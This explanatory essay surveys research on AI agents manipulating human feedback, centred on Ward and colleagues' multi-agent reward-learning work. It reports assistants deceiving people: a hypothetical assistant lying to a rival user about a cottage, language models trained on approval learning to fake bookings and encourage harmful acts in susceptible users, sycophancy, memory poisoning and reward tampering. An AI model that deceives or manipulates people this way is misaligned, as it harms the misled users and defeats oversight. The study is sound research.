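# Manipulating a person's feedback to change what their AI assistant learns

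## How an assistant learns what a person wants

Many AI assistants learn what their users want from what the users say and do. An assistant that works properly can still go wrong if somebody influences the user, because the user's words and actions change and the assistant learns a different goal from them. In *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022) drew attention to a case they thought researchers had neglected, in which a second AI agent working for someone else influences the user.

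Suppose Marta and Tom each want to rent a cottage for the last week of July, and each leaves the booking to an AI assistant. Only two cottages are left, one beside a lake and one in the hills, miles from any water. Tom's assistant has learned from earlier holidays that he likes to swim, so it is about to book the lake cottage. Marta wants that cottage too, and her assistant falsely tells Tom in a message that the lake is closed to swimmers. Tom tells his own assistant to book the cottage in the hills, and Marta gets the one by the lake. Tom's assistant drew a sensible conclusion from the evidence Tom gave it, and nobody had to break into it.

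In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions to score as highly as possible. Its policy is the rule that gives an action for each thing it might observe. The reward function is the rule that determines the score, and it is hard to write by hand. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) repeats a textbook example of a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward each time it cleans up dirt. The robot's highest-scoring policy is to dump the dirt back on the floor and clean it up again, indefinitely.

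The alternative is reward learning, in which the designer leaves the reward function unspecified and the system estimates it from human feedback. Feedback here means anything a person says or does that gives information about their preferences. As Kenton, Everitt and colleagues noted in *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021), one advantage is that people can train agents on tasks they can judge but could not demonstrate.

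### The assistance game

In inverse reinforcement learning, an early version of reward learning, a machine watches a person act, assumes that the person acts well, and infers which reward function would explain the behaviour. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that this does not specify what the machine should do with the reward function it infers. A robot that watches someone in the morning will correctly infer that the person wants coffee, but the robot's goal should be for the person to have coffee, rather than to get coffee for itself.

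Their solution was a model that researchers now call the assistance game. In it, a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant doesn't know θ (theta), a number or list of numbers that determines the reward function and so represents what the person wants.

1. Chance draws a starting state of the world, s, and a value of θ. The person sees θ and the assistant does not, although both know in advance how likely each value is.
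2. Both observe the state of the world, and each chooses an action.
3. Both receive the same reward, R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), where a_H is the person's action and a_A the assistant's. Each sees what the other did.
4. The world moves to a new state, which depends on the old state, the two actions and chance. Play returns to step 2.

The assistant's policy can depend only on what has happened so far, while the person's can also depend on θ. The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less than earlier ones. The assistant "receives" a reward only in the sense that the reward counts towards its objective. *Biased reward-learning in CIRL*, an online critique, observes that the assistant never sees the reward's value. If it did, it might infer θ from the rewards and need the person less.

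Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the assistant loses nothing by basing its choices only on the current state of the world and its current belief about θ. The person's past words and actions then affect the assistant's later behaviour only by changing that state or that belief.

Their example shows how a robot's belief about what a person wants determines its choice. A person and a robot make office supplies. Each paperclip is worth θ to the person and each staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. The person moves first and can make two staples, one of each, or two paperclips. The robot then makes 90 staples, 50 of each, or 90 paperclips. At the start, the robot treats every value of θ as equally likely, so its average estimate is 1/2. If it acted on that estimate, it would make 50 of each, which is worth 50, rather than 90 of either item, which is worth 45.

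Now suppose that people make two staples when θ is below 1/3, two paperclips when it is above 2/3, and one of each in between. The robot sees the person make two staples and infers that θ is between 0 and 1/3, so its average estimate drops to 1/6. By that estimate, 90 staples are worth 90 × 5/6 = 75, while 50 of each are still worth 50, so the robot makes 90 staples. The person's making two staples changed the robot's estimate and therefore its choice, much as stating a preference would.

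People who understand this will sometimes act in order to teach. Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples, but should make one of each. If they make two staples, a robot that assumes people simply take whatever is best at that moment will make 90 more, for a total value of 92 × 0.51, or about 46.9. If they make one of each, they lose 0.02 on their own move, but the robot makes 50 of each and the total comes to 51. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same effect when a simulated person steered a robot around a grid and the robot then acted alone. Across 500 randomly drawn reward functions, the robot lost less reward after demonstrations designed to teach than after demonstrations that headed straight for the best spot.

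Even when a person and an assistant want exactly the same thing, the person's feedback does not directly reveal their preferences. What the assistant can conclude from one action depends on what the person would have done under every other value of θ. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes this dependence as a distinctive feature of these games. The assistant therefore needs a model of how people behave, and in the grid simulation the most useful model assumed behaviour somewhere between random and perfect. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from what it sees, while one that expects perfect behaviour cannot distinguish between the many preferences that would produce the same perfect route.

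The game assumes that people know their own values and act on them rationally, or at least irrationally in one specific, predictable way. According to the critique mentioned above, both assumptions are false. One commenter thought these were minor failings, asking how an AI could be expected to work out what a person wants if the person cannot. That is a fair reply when the confusion is the person's own, but it is much weaker when somebody else has caused it, because then there was a right answer and the assistant would otherwise have had a decent chance of finding it.

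Learning is hard in these games even when nobody interferes. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, studied a version that repeats over many rounds. In each round, the person sees θ and acts, the assistant sees only the action and responds, and both get the same reward, which the assistant can observe. They gave efficient learning methods for both players that, over enough rounds, guarantee roughly 63% (1 − 1/e) of the reward the best pair of policies would get. They also proved that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, assuming a conjecture that most computer scientists believe. These are worst-case results, and typical cases may go better.

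### How current systems learn from people

Most assistants people use today are large language models (LLMs), programs that produce text by predicting which words come next. Their developers shape them with several kinds of feedback. Some change a model that everyone shares, and others change only how the assistant responds to one user.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) belongs to the shared kind. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes its simplest form. Human workers, called annotators, rank several possible answers by some criterion, such as which is less harmful. If more than one annotator ranks the same answers, the developer combines their rankings. The developer uses the results to build a reward model, which scores any answer the LLM might produce, and then adjusts the LLM to make high-scoring answers more likely. Newer methods such as direct preference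 optimisation train on the same sort of comparisons without a separate reward model.

In RLHF, the person who gives the feedback is usually not the person the assistant will serve. Coyne distinguishes three roles an annotator might have: extending the designers' judgment to new cases, giving evidence about some fact or about what the community thinks, or deciding with some authority as a representative of the public. Whichever role the annotator has, the reward model does not describe Tom and his liking for lakes.

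Users' ratings can also affect the shared model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, and that the clicks had likely amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Although a single click has very little effect in such a system, the combined clicks changed the assistant for everybody, including people who had never rated anything.

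Through memory, an assistant learns about each user separately. ChatGPT has had a form of memory since April 2024, when it mostly saved details that users asked it to remember. Since April 2025 it has also drawn on past conversations in the background. According to *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 announcement of a newer version, a user who once wrote "I'm vegetarian" should, for example, get vegetarian suggestions when they later ask for help with meals, and one who mentions living near San Francisco should get local options without asking. Memory can also draw on files and the content of connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. The assistant can therefore learn about its user from text that somebody else wrote, which gives attackers one way to carry out memory poisoning, the planting of false facts or preferences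 in an assistant's memory.

Anthropic's assistant, Claude, has a similar feature. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, from August 2026, Claude now adds to its memory during a conversation instead of summarising afterwards, and it uses the same memory in ordinary chat and in Cowork, a product to which users hand over whole tasks. A preference that Claude picks up in conversation can thus affect work it later does on its own. Memory is on by default for individual plans. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can read, edit and delete what the memory contains. Users who check it therefore have some chance of catching a mistake.

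These memories are mostly short notes and summaries, and they don't contain a table of probabilities over θ. Some research systems come closer to the theory. *HabitusMem* (2026) treats memory as a set of beliefs about the user, and the agent acts to minimize its expected loss under those beliefs. Its example is a user who has repeatedly turned down one brand of wine and now asks for a bottle without naming a brand. The method in *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) builds a compact representation of each user from their reactions during conversation, without changing the underlying model.

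Individual learning can also feed into shared learning. OpenAI, for example, may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left the relevant setting on. But individual learning matters most in the case of Marta and Tom, because one message to one person can be enough to change what that person's assistant learns.

### Four parties and five things to keep apart

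Marta and Tom's story has four parties. In the notation, H stands for human and A for assistant, and the subscripts M and T mark the manipulator's side and the target's side. Marta is H_M, with preferences θ_M, and her assistant, A_M, is the manipulator. Tom is H_T, the human target, with preferences θ_T, and his assistant is A_T. Like any assistant, A_M has to learn θ_M from Marta, who may not know what it is doing on her behalf.

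Ward and colleagues model this as two human-AI teams in one world. Each team has its own reward function, and each person knows their own preferences, which their assistant has to infer. In Ward's informal online summary of the paper (2022), under the same title, every player also sees what the others do, so A_M can watch Tom's feedback as well as Marta's. Ward stresses that in an assistance game the person is part of the assistant's environment, so the assistant can account for how its actions will affect the feedback. With two teams, A_M's environment also includes Tom.

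Ward (2021), in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, the talk that preceded the paper, drew reward learning as a chain in which the person's preferences shape what the person does, which informs what the assistant does, which affects the reward. It helps to split this chain further, into five things that people often conflate when they talk about "what the user wants". The table shows all five for the cottage booking and for a variant of the office-supplies game in which the person strongly prefers paperclips (θ = 0.9) but for some reason makes two staples.

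| | Cottage booking | Office supplies |
|---|---|---|
| True preferences | Tom wants to swim | θ = 0.9 |
| Feedback | Tom asks for the hills | The person makes two staples |
| Learned reward | The hills score above the lake | The robot estimates θ at 1/6 |
| Assistant's behaviour | It books the hills | It makes 90 staples |
| Outcome | A week without swimming | Staples worth 9 to the person, where 90 paperclips would have been worth 81 |

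A change at one link may not carry through to the next. In the office-supplies game, the robot makes 90 staples whenever its estimate of θ is below 4/9, so influence that moved the estimate from 1/6 to 2/5 would change the learned reward but not the robot's behaviour. If another family had already taken the lake cottage, the false message would have changed what Tom's assistant tried to book but would not have been the reason he missed his swim.

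Other people can change a person's true preferences too. If Marta's assistant had sent Tom such good photographs of the hills that he lost interest in swimming, his request for the hills would have been accurate feedback about a new θ_T. The 2016 assistance game cannot represent this because θ keeps one value throughout. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues let θ differ from round to round, but their guarantees require the whole sequence of values to be fixed before play begins, so that nothing anyone does during the game can affect it. They also proved fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn when an adversary can choose the person's preferences in response to earlier rounds.

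## Two problems known by 2020: steering one's own learning and misreporting one's own wishes

By 2020, researchers had described two ways feedback goes wrong because someone gains from distorting it. An assistant can influence the person who teaches it, and so learn a reward function that is easier to satisfy. When several people teach one system, any of them can misreport their wishes to move its behavior closer to what they want. Marta and Tom's case resembles both problems, but the remedies researchers found for those problems do not cover it.

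### An agent that steers its own learning

An assistant that acts while it is still learning can affect the feedback it gets next. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated personal assistant that learns from its user's ratings. If the assistant gets the user hooked on games, the user's preferences become easier to predict and therefore easier to satisfy, and the ratings go up. The user might have objected at the outset, but their preferences have changed by the time they give those ratings. Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter had earlier called this sort of influence "feedback tampering".

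The problem does not appear in most simulated training environments, because they deliver the reward through a channel the agent cannot alter. Kumar and colleagues built an environment in which the reward is the distance between two blocks in the same room as the agent, so the agent can change its reward by pushing the blocks instead of doing its task.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) shows when an agent can steer its own learning and what it gains by doing so. In the paper's running example, a child who cannot decide between becoming a banker and becoming a doctor asks one parent and adopts the answer as a goal. The child's only choice is which parent to ask. Banking is the easier goal to achieve, so a child who learns to want it gets a reward of 10, while a child who learns to want medicine gets 1.

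If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", it can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask. A child who wants the highest reward will ask the mother. Armstrong and colleagues call a learning process like this riggable.

Now suppose that each parent is equally likely to give either answer, whatever the other would say. The child has a one-half chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so it cannot push its expected goal in either direction, and the process is unriggable. The child's choice still matters, because half the time the parents would disagree, and then the goal depends on which of them the child asks.

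If the parents always agree and the child doesn't know on what, then by asking, the child only learns something that was already settled. The process is then uninfluenceable.

The exact definitions use h for a complete history of what the agent did and observed, π for the agent's policy, and μ for the environment, which includes what each parent would say. A learning process gives every reward function R a probability for each history, P(R | h). The process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent will end up with,

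Σ_h P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

is the same for every policy π, and stays so from any point partway through. It is uninfluenceable if some rule P(R | μ) links reward functions to environments alone, so that

P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) P(μ | h).

The history then matters only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. No such rule exists for the parents who answer independently. In the world where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking the mother makes banking certain and asking the father makes medicine certain, so the rule would have to assign both banking and medicine to the same world.

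Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it earns a reward if its own colour wins. Before the toss, the agent may swap the rewards, so that it earns one if the other colour wins instead. Whether it swaps or not, the chance that it will be rewarded for a white win is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps anyway, because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

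A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that is certain to earn less reward by every standard it might learn. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point whichever career the child ends up wanting. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is better than the 1 it would get by asking the father, even though asking her is the worse move by the standard of either career. Armstrong and colleagues proved that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way. For any riggable process, the reward functions can be relabelled so that the best policy does give up reward this way.

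They also trained simulated agents on a small grid, where the agent could walk to either parent, to a pile of money or to a stethoscope. Each step reduced the agent's reward by 0.1, and an agent that had asked nobody split its goal evenly between the two careers. In one run, both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent's beliefs already reflected this. It avoided asking and went for the money. This scored 4.9 by its own mixed goal, which is half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step. The same walk scored −0.1 by the goal both parents would have given it, while fetching the stethoscope would have scored 0.9.

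The proposed remedy is to define the goal by a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under different circumstances. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function somebody will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now can write the function itself. If it is instead told to maximise what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched the agent on, forging the note gains it nothing, because the forgery is no evidence of what would otherwise have been there. On the grid, the agent with a counterfactual goal took the mother's answer as correct whether or not the agent went to hear it, and walked straight to the stethoscope.

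Armstrong and colleagues point out that this would require designers to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as "asking" and as a "parent". They also note that a learning process people can modify while the agent is running is almost certainly riggable. That is a problem for assistants, because their users usually want to be able to correct them as they go.

### The sister who speaks to the parents first

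These guarantees all concern what the learner itself can do. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider a third party, and the following extension of their example is not theirs.

Suppose the child has a sister who wants the only opening at the family bank. Both parents believe the child should be a banker, but before the child asks, the sister persuades them that banking would make the child miserable, so both now say "doctor". The child would hear the same answer from either parent and can do nothing to change it, so the process is still uninfluenceable under the definition, which compares the learner's policies while holding the environment fixed. The sister is part of that environment. The child ends up with a goal worth 1 instead of 10 without having rigged anything.

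The counterfactual remedy fails here too, because the sister would have spoken to the parents even if the child had never asked. A designer could define the goal as what the parents would have said without her interference, but would then need to know that there was a sister, what she said, and which parts of it were interference rather than good advice. An envelope that the parents sealed before she spoke would be safe from her, but it would leave out everything they have sensibly changed their minds about since.

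### Language models trained on their users' approval

The agents on the grid had hand-built beliefs and a few moves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether ordinary training would lead a language model to influence the feedback it received. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025.

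They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and behaved almost entirely well. The model talked with simulated users, played by other language models, who rated its answers. The researchers then adjusted the model to make answers like the best-rated ones more likely and answers like the worst-rated ones less likely, and repeated the whole procedure with the updated model. They used four kinds of conversation:

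- a user in a therapy-style chat wants to do something harmful, such as take drugs
- a user asks for a booking, but the booking tool fails and the user cannot see this
- a user is undecided about a harmful step and asks for advice
- a user asks a political question that gives away their own opinion.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model learned to encourage drug use and theft in users who wanted encouragement, and to agree with political views however extreme. In a booking example from Williams and colleagues, a user wants a table for an anniversary dinner, the restaurant's system returns an error, and the model says it has reserved the table. The model learned to lie without being told to, because users couldn't check its claims and gave poor ratings when it mentioned an error and good ones when it reported success.

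For the therapy chats, the researchers tested whether this also happened when only some users could be won over easily. A few users had backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and they rewarded encouragement. The rest had backgrounds that suggested independence, and their ratings favoured sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them and encouraged harmful behaviour in them alone. It did so even when the backgrounds did not mention gullibility, so it could identify these users from other clues.

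Selective misbehaviour is hard to catch. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, models trained with users of whom 2% were susceptible scored no worse than the original model. Adding safety data to the training examples improved the test scores but did little to reduce misbehaviour in the therapy chats, even when it made up to three quarters of the examples. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training generally worked better. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about reservations but began to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

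No real people took part, and Williams and colleagues describe the users' behavior in the advice conversations as unrealistic. The models were also small, with at most 27 billion parameters. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often a commercial assistant would do this. They do show that approval ratings can be enough to produce manipulation, without a hostile designer or an instruction to deceive. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 was a milder case with real users.

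A model can also skew its own training without changing anyone's mind. In RLHF, annotators compare answers that the model wrote, and their comparisons record which answer is better but not why. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a model so that its good answers tended to contain the word "AI" and its poor answers did not. The judges preferred the good answers, the reward model learned to favour the word as well as the quality, and the share of answers containing the word rose from 19% to practically all. In a related test, the same mechanism amplified brand promotion and political propaganda. Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and bias, and they leave open whether ordinary training ever produces one.

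### Several people teaching one system

In all these cases, the people who give feedback have nothing to gain by misleading the system. That changes when one system serves several people who want different things. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extended the assistance game to a robot that works for a group. Each person has a private reward function, and the robot tries to maximise some combination of them, such as the sum. When a robot serves one person, they share the same objective, so the person has every reason to teach it well. In a group, each member cares about their own reward rather than the combined reward the robot tries to maximise.

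Fickinger and colleagues studied games in which people first demonstrate what they like and the robot then acts. They asked whether such a game can be straightforward, meaning that each person has one course of action that is best for them whatever the others do. If it isn't, people have to guess what the others will demonstrate and adjust their own demonstrations accordingly.

In 1973, the philosopher Allan Gibbard answered a similar question about voting. His theorem implies that when people care far more about the robot's later behaviour than about the demonstration itself, only two sorts of deterministic method are straightforward. One restricts the robot to two possible courses of action, and the other lets a single person decide. Methods that involve chance do little better, since the straightforward ones must be random mixtures of two-option methods and methods in which one person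 chooses from a fixed menu. The theorem shows that opportunities for manipulation must exist, but not how common or harmful they are.

Fickinger and colleagues wrote a program that searches for the demonstration that best serves the person giving it. They ran it on a five-by-six grid with three features, where two people, A and B, each show a robot one route and the robot infers a single reward function from both. B likes the first two features and is indifferent to the third. An honest demonstration served B best when A cared only about the first feature, but when A cared only about the third, the program found a misleading route that served B better.

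A person can steer what the robot learns by exaggerating their demonstration. The robot learns a reward function that makes its behaviour match the average of the demonstrations. Suppose two people each demonstrate for ten steps. The first wants the robot to spend six steps on grass, and the second spends two there in their demonstration. If the first person honestly demonstrates six, the average is four, but if they spend all ten steps on grass, the average is six, which is what they wanted.

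A second paper that year, by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), also titled *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, shows that for this family of methods a computer can quickly work out the best misleading demonstration, so we can't count on good lies being too hard to find. The paper also compares this result with Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and that learned from the messages people sent it. In less than a day, pranksters got Tay to make racist remarks, partly by sending extreme messages, which is a similar kind of exaggeration.

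The same paper shows that people have less reason to mislead a robot when their demonstrations directly affect them. Someone who teaches a robot to stock shelves by stocking their own shop, for example, would have to live with shelves they didn't want if they misled it. Fickinger and colleagues proved that if people care enough about these direct consequences, honesty is everybody's best choice under any learning method. Weaker concern about the consequences can still reduce manipulation. In a vote with three voters and three options, the share of possible preferences that leave room for manipulation fell from a third to a ninth once the act of voting mattered to people as much as the result did. Ranking two answers from a language model has no such consequences for the annotator, so RLHF needs some other protection.

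### What it costs to make honesty pay

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked what a developer would give up to get that protection. They assume that each of k annotators gives weights to the features of an answer and values the answer at the weighted sum of those features. The developer estimates the weights from the annotators' comparisons and looks for the policy with the highest social welfare, which is the average value across annotators. A learning method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by answering as though they had different weights.

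Existing methods are not strategyproof, as a small example from one paper shows. To illustrate its numbers, suppose Ana cares only about brevity and Ben only about warmth. The model can adopt style A, which scores 1/2 for brevity and 1/2 for warmth, or style B, which scores 3/4 for brevity and 0 for warmth. Ana then pretends to dislike warmth exactly as much as she likes brevity.

| | Style A | Style B |
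|---|---|---|
| True value to Ana | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| True value to Ben | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1 | 3/4 |
| Value Ana pretends to get | 0 | 3/4 |
| Total after Ana's lie | 1/2 | 3/4 |

With honest reports, the developer picks style A. After the lie, style B appears better, so the developer picks it instead. Ana's true reward then rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and Ben's falls from 1/2 to 0.

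A single lie can do much more damage than that. Kleine Buening and colleagues constructed a case in which one option is almost as good as possible for everyone except one annotator, who gets nothing from it. The only alternative is worth very little to that annotator and nothing to anybody else, but it has a lot of a feature that no one cares about. The annotator gets the alternative chosen by claiming to care intensely about that feature. Welfare then falls from nearly the maximum to a level that can be made arbitrarily close to zero. This is a worst case for one recent learning method, and ordinary disagreements among annotators would rarely take this form.

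A developer could insist on a strategyproof method, but with k annotators, any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof turns the learning method into a voting rule. A deterministic rule under which nobody ever gains by lying must either follow one fixed annotator or always choose between the same two options, by a close relative of the theorem that Fickinger and colleagues used. For example, a rule might follow the first of ten annotators, whose favourite option is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to the other nine, while her second choice is worth almost 1 to all ten. The rule picks her favourite, for a total of about 1, when nearly 10 was available. A rule that always chooses between the same two options does no better in the worst case, since both may be almost worthless to everyone. More data doesn't help, because the loss remains even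 when the developer knows every reported weight exactly.

Kleine Buening and colleagues get around this limit by adding assumptions. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate each annotator's weights from their comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median weight across all annotators.
3. Give each policy the lowest value it could have under any weights within the margins of error.
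4. Choose the policy for which that lowest value is highest.

Using the median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose three annotators give warmth the weights 0, 1 and 1. If the first reports −5 instead, the average drops from 2/3 to −1 and a system that uses it becomes cold, but the median stays at 1.

A median alone isn't enough, because annotators can still trade one feature off against another, as Ana did. The added assumption is that the system can set each feature independently, within fixed limits. The best policy then maximizes each feature with a positive median weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one, so only the sign of the median matters. If the median weight on warmth is negative, an annotator who wants more warmth already counts on the positive side, and exaggerating that wish changes nothing. Ana and Ben's example breaks the assumption, because brevity and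 warmth come in two fixed packages. Real answers often break it too, since a very short answer has little room for detail.

Even with this assumption, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can flip a sign and let an annotator gain a little by lying. The bound on this gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per annotator, so quadrupling the comparisons halves it, provided that they cover the full range of things the system might do.

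Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that welfare approaches the best possible as the number of annotators and comparisons grows. They argue that the median ends up close to the average, which is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average. But using the median prevents people who really have a strong need from swaying the result, as well as people who exaggerate one. If nine people in ten give a feature a weight of −1 and the tenth gives it 20, the median is −1 and the average is 1.1, and recruiting more people in the same proportions will not close the gap.

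In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) ask which ways of combining people's preferences are strategyproof, leaving aside how to estimate those preferences. By their account, a method is strategyproof exactly when each person in effect gets their favourite item from a menu of possible system behaviours, and nothing that person reports can change the menu. One such method takes a separate vote on each decision the system will face and counts only which side each person is on, so people gain nothing by claiming to feel strongly.

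Another method, random dictatorship, draws one participant at random and follows that person's wishes. It is fair in a sense, but it can be very wasteful. If ten people have ten different favourites but share a second choice they like almost as much, the method picks one person's favourite even though the second choice would have pleased all ten.

A single ordinary user's ratings can also change what a shared model tells everyone, even on matters of fact. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found this in experiments on small open models.

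None of these protections would have got Tom his swim. A strategyproof method removes people's reasons to lie about what they want, but Tom had no reason to lie because his assistant worked for him alone, and he asked for the hills in good faith. An uninfluenceable learning process stops an assistant from steering what it learns, but Tom's assistant never tried to. In feedback tampering, the learner corrupts its own feedback, and in multi-principal games, people misrepresent their own wishes. Neither problem involves an agent corrupting what another person tells that person's own assistant. Ward's 2021 talk set out when an agent would gain by doing so.

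## 2021: why an agent would want to change what someone else's assistant learns

In his July 2021 talk, Ward defined a problem using an existing way of drawing decisions as graphs and a pattern in those graphs that other researchers had already named manipulation. He did not report any experiments or prove any theorems.

### Decisions drawn as graphs

An influence diagram shows what an agent knows, what it can affect and what it gains. Circles stand for chance events, squares for decisions and diamonds for rewards. An arrow into a square means that when the agent decides, it knows the thing the arrow comes from. Any other arrow means one thing affects another. The arrows never form a loop, and none leads out of a diamond.

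Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, use the example of a lecturer who must decide whether to put a lecture online. The lecturer's reward is how well the students do in a test. Going online affects the results directly, and it also affects them through attendance:

decision → attendance → test results

Student illness affects attendance too, but the lecturer cannot influence it. The lecturer also knows what reviewers thought of a recent paper, which is irrelevant to the test.

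An agent has a control incentive over a variable if it can influence the variable and gain reward by doing so. The lecturer has one over attendance, but not over illness, which the lecturer would want to control but can't, or over the reviews, which the lecturer can't influence and would gain nothing here by influencing. An earlier definition included anything an agent would want to control if it could, so under it a chess program always had an incentive to make its opponent resign immediately. Carey and colleagues wanted a definition that excluded such cases.

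The exact version compares two situations. Let k be what the agent knows when it decides, U its reward, and X_d the value that the variable X would have if the agent chose d. There is a control incentive over X if, for every best policy, some k that can arise and some alternative decision d give

E[U with X set to X_d | k] ≠ E[U | k],

where E stands for the expected value and everything except X and its effects stays as it was. Suppose that going online would cost the students 6 points through lower attendance and gain them 4 because they could replay the lecture. The lecturer does best to stay offline. If attendance fell to its online level while the lecture stayed offline, the results would drop by 6 points, so the lecturer has a control incentive over attendance.

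Carey and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision allows a control incentive over X exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. Without such a path, there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. A path means that some set of numbers would produce the incentive, but the real numbers may not. For example, if students learned just as much at home as in the lecture hall, attendance would not affect their results, despite the arrow between them.

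In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) applied the same idea, under the fuller name "instrumental control incentive", to an algorithm that recommends posts and earns reward from clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The algorithm may therefore earn more reward by making the user's opinions more extreme and the user more predictable, although its designers only wanted it to match posts to people's interests.

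### A pattern called manipulation

That algorithm is the only decision-maker in its diagram. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch had extended influence diagrams to games by labelling each decision and each reward with the player it belongs to. Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, used these larger diagrams to work out when a player has any reason to prefer one action to another. They found that four patterns of paths cover every case, as long as players ignore distinctions that make no difference to them. Antos and Pfeffer (2008), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, describe the four informally:

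- direct effect: a player's action affects its own reward without passing through anyone else's decision
- manipulation: a player gets another to do what it wants through its effect on the other's reward
- signalling: a player knows something that matters to another player, and chooses an action that conveys it
- revealing or denying: a player lets information reach another player, or blocks it.

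Reward learning is itself a case of signalling, as Ward pointed out, since the person's actions convey θ to the assistant.

Ward restated manipulation in terms of control incentives. One agent has a manipulation incentive over another if it has a control incentive over the other's decision and can influence the other's reward. He called this equivalent to Pfeffer and Gal's pattern, but in Antos and Pfeffer's version, the influence on the target's reward must bypass the target's own decision. A threat to get Tom's holiday cancelled meets this condition if Marta's assistant can carry it out, because it can then hurt him whatever he decides. The false message about the lake hurts him only because he acts on it, so in Antos and Pfeffer's scheme it is closer to signalling.

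Ward's wording requires only that a path exists, so it covers both the lie and the threat. That suits the problem he had in mind, but it means the requirement about the target's reward excludes little, because almost anything that influences a person's decision can affect that person's reward through the decision.

### From one assistant to the other

With two human-AI teams, the pattern runs through two members of the target's team. Write D for a decision, R for a team's reward, and a dashed arrow for one or more arrows in a row. By Ward's conditions, A_M may have an incentive to manipulate H_T if the diagram contains both of these paths:

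D(A_M) ⇢ D(H_T) ⇢ D(A_T) → R_M

D(A_M) → R_T

The manipulator can influence the target's feedback. That feedback influences what the target's assistant does, which affects the manipulator's reward. The manipulator can also affect the target's reward. In Marta and Tom's case, the longer path has three steps.

1. D(A_M) ⇢ D(H_T): Marta's assistant sends the message, and Tom reads it before he gives his instructions. If a spam filter catches it, nothing further happens.
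2. D(H_T) ⇢ D(A_T): Tom asks for the hills. His assistant sees the request, concludes that he would be happier there, and makes the booking.
3. D(A_T) → R_M: With Tom in the hills, the lake cottage is free for Marta. If there had been ten cottages by the lake, his booking would have made no difference to her.

The diagram has no separate shape for the learned reward, which is part of the rule in the middle step by which Tom's assistant turns feedback into action. The same paths could appear in a diagram where the assistant learns nothing and only carries out orders. Ward therefore had to add in words that he was interested in cases where the incentive to manipulate the person comes from an incentive to influence what the person's assistant learns.

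### Three changes to the story

Marta gains nothing directly from Tom saying "book the hills"; her assistant's incentive to lie comes from the cottage she gets as a result. Suppose the lake cottage is worth 10 to her and the one in the hills 2. Without her assistant's false message, Tom's assistant takes the lake cottage and she gets 2. With it, she gets 10, so her assistant gains 8 by lying. The table shows how three changes affect that gain.

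| | Marta's reward without the message | Marta's reward with the message |
|---|---|---|
| The story as told | 2 | 10 |
| Tom's request never reaches his assistant | 2 | 2 |
| Tom's assistant already knows what he wants | 2 | 2 |
| Tom makes the booking himself | 2 | 10 |

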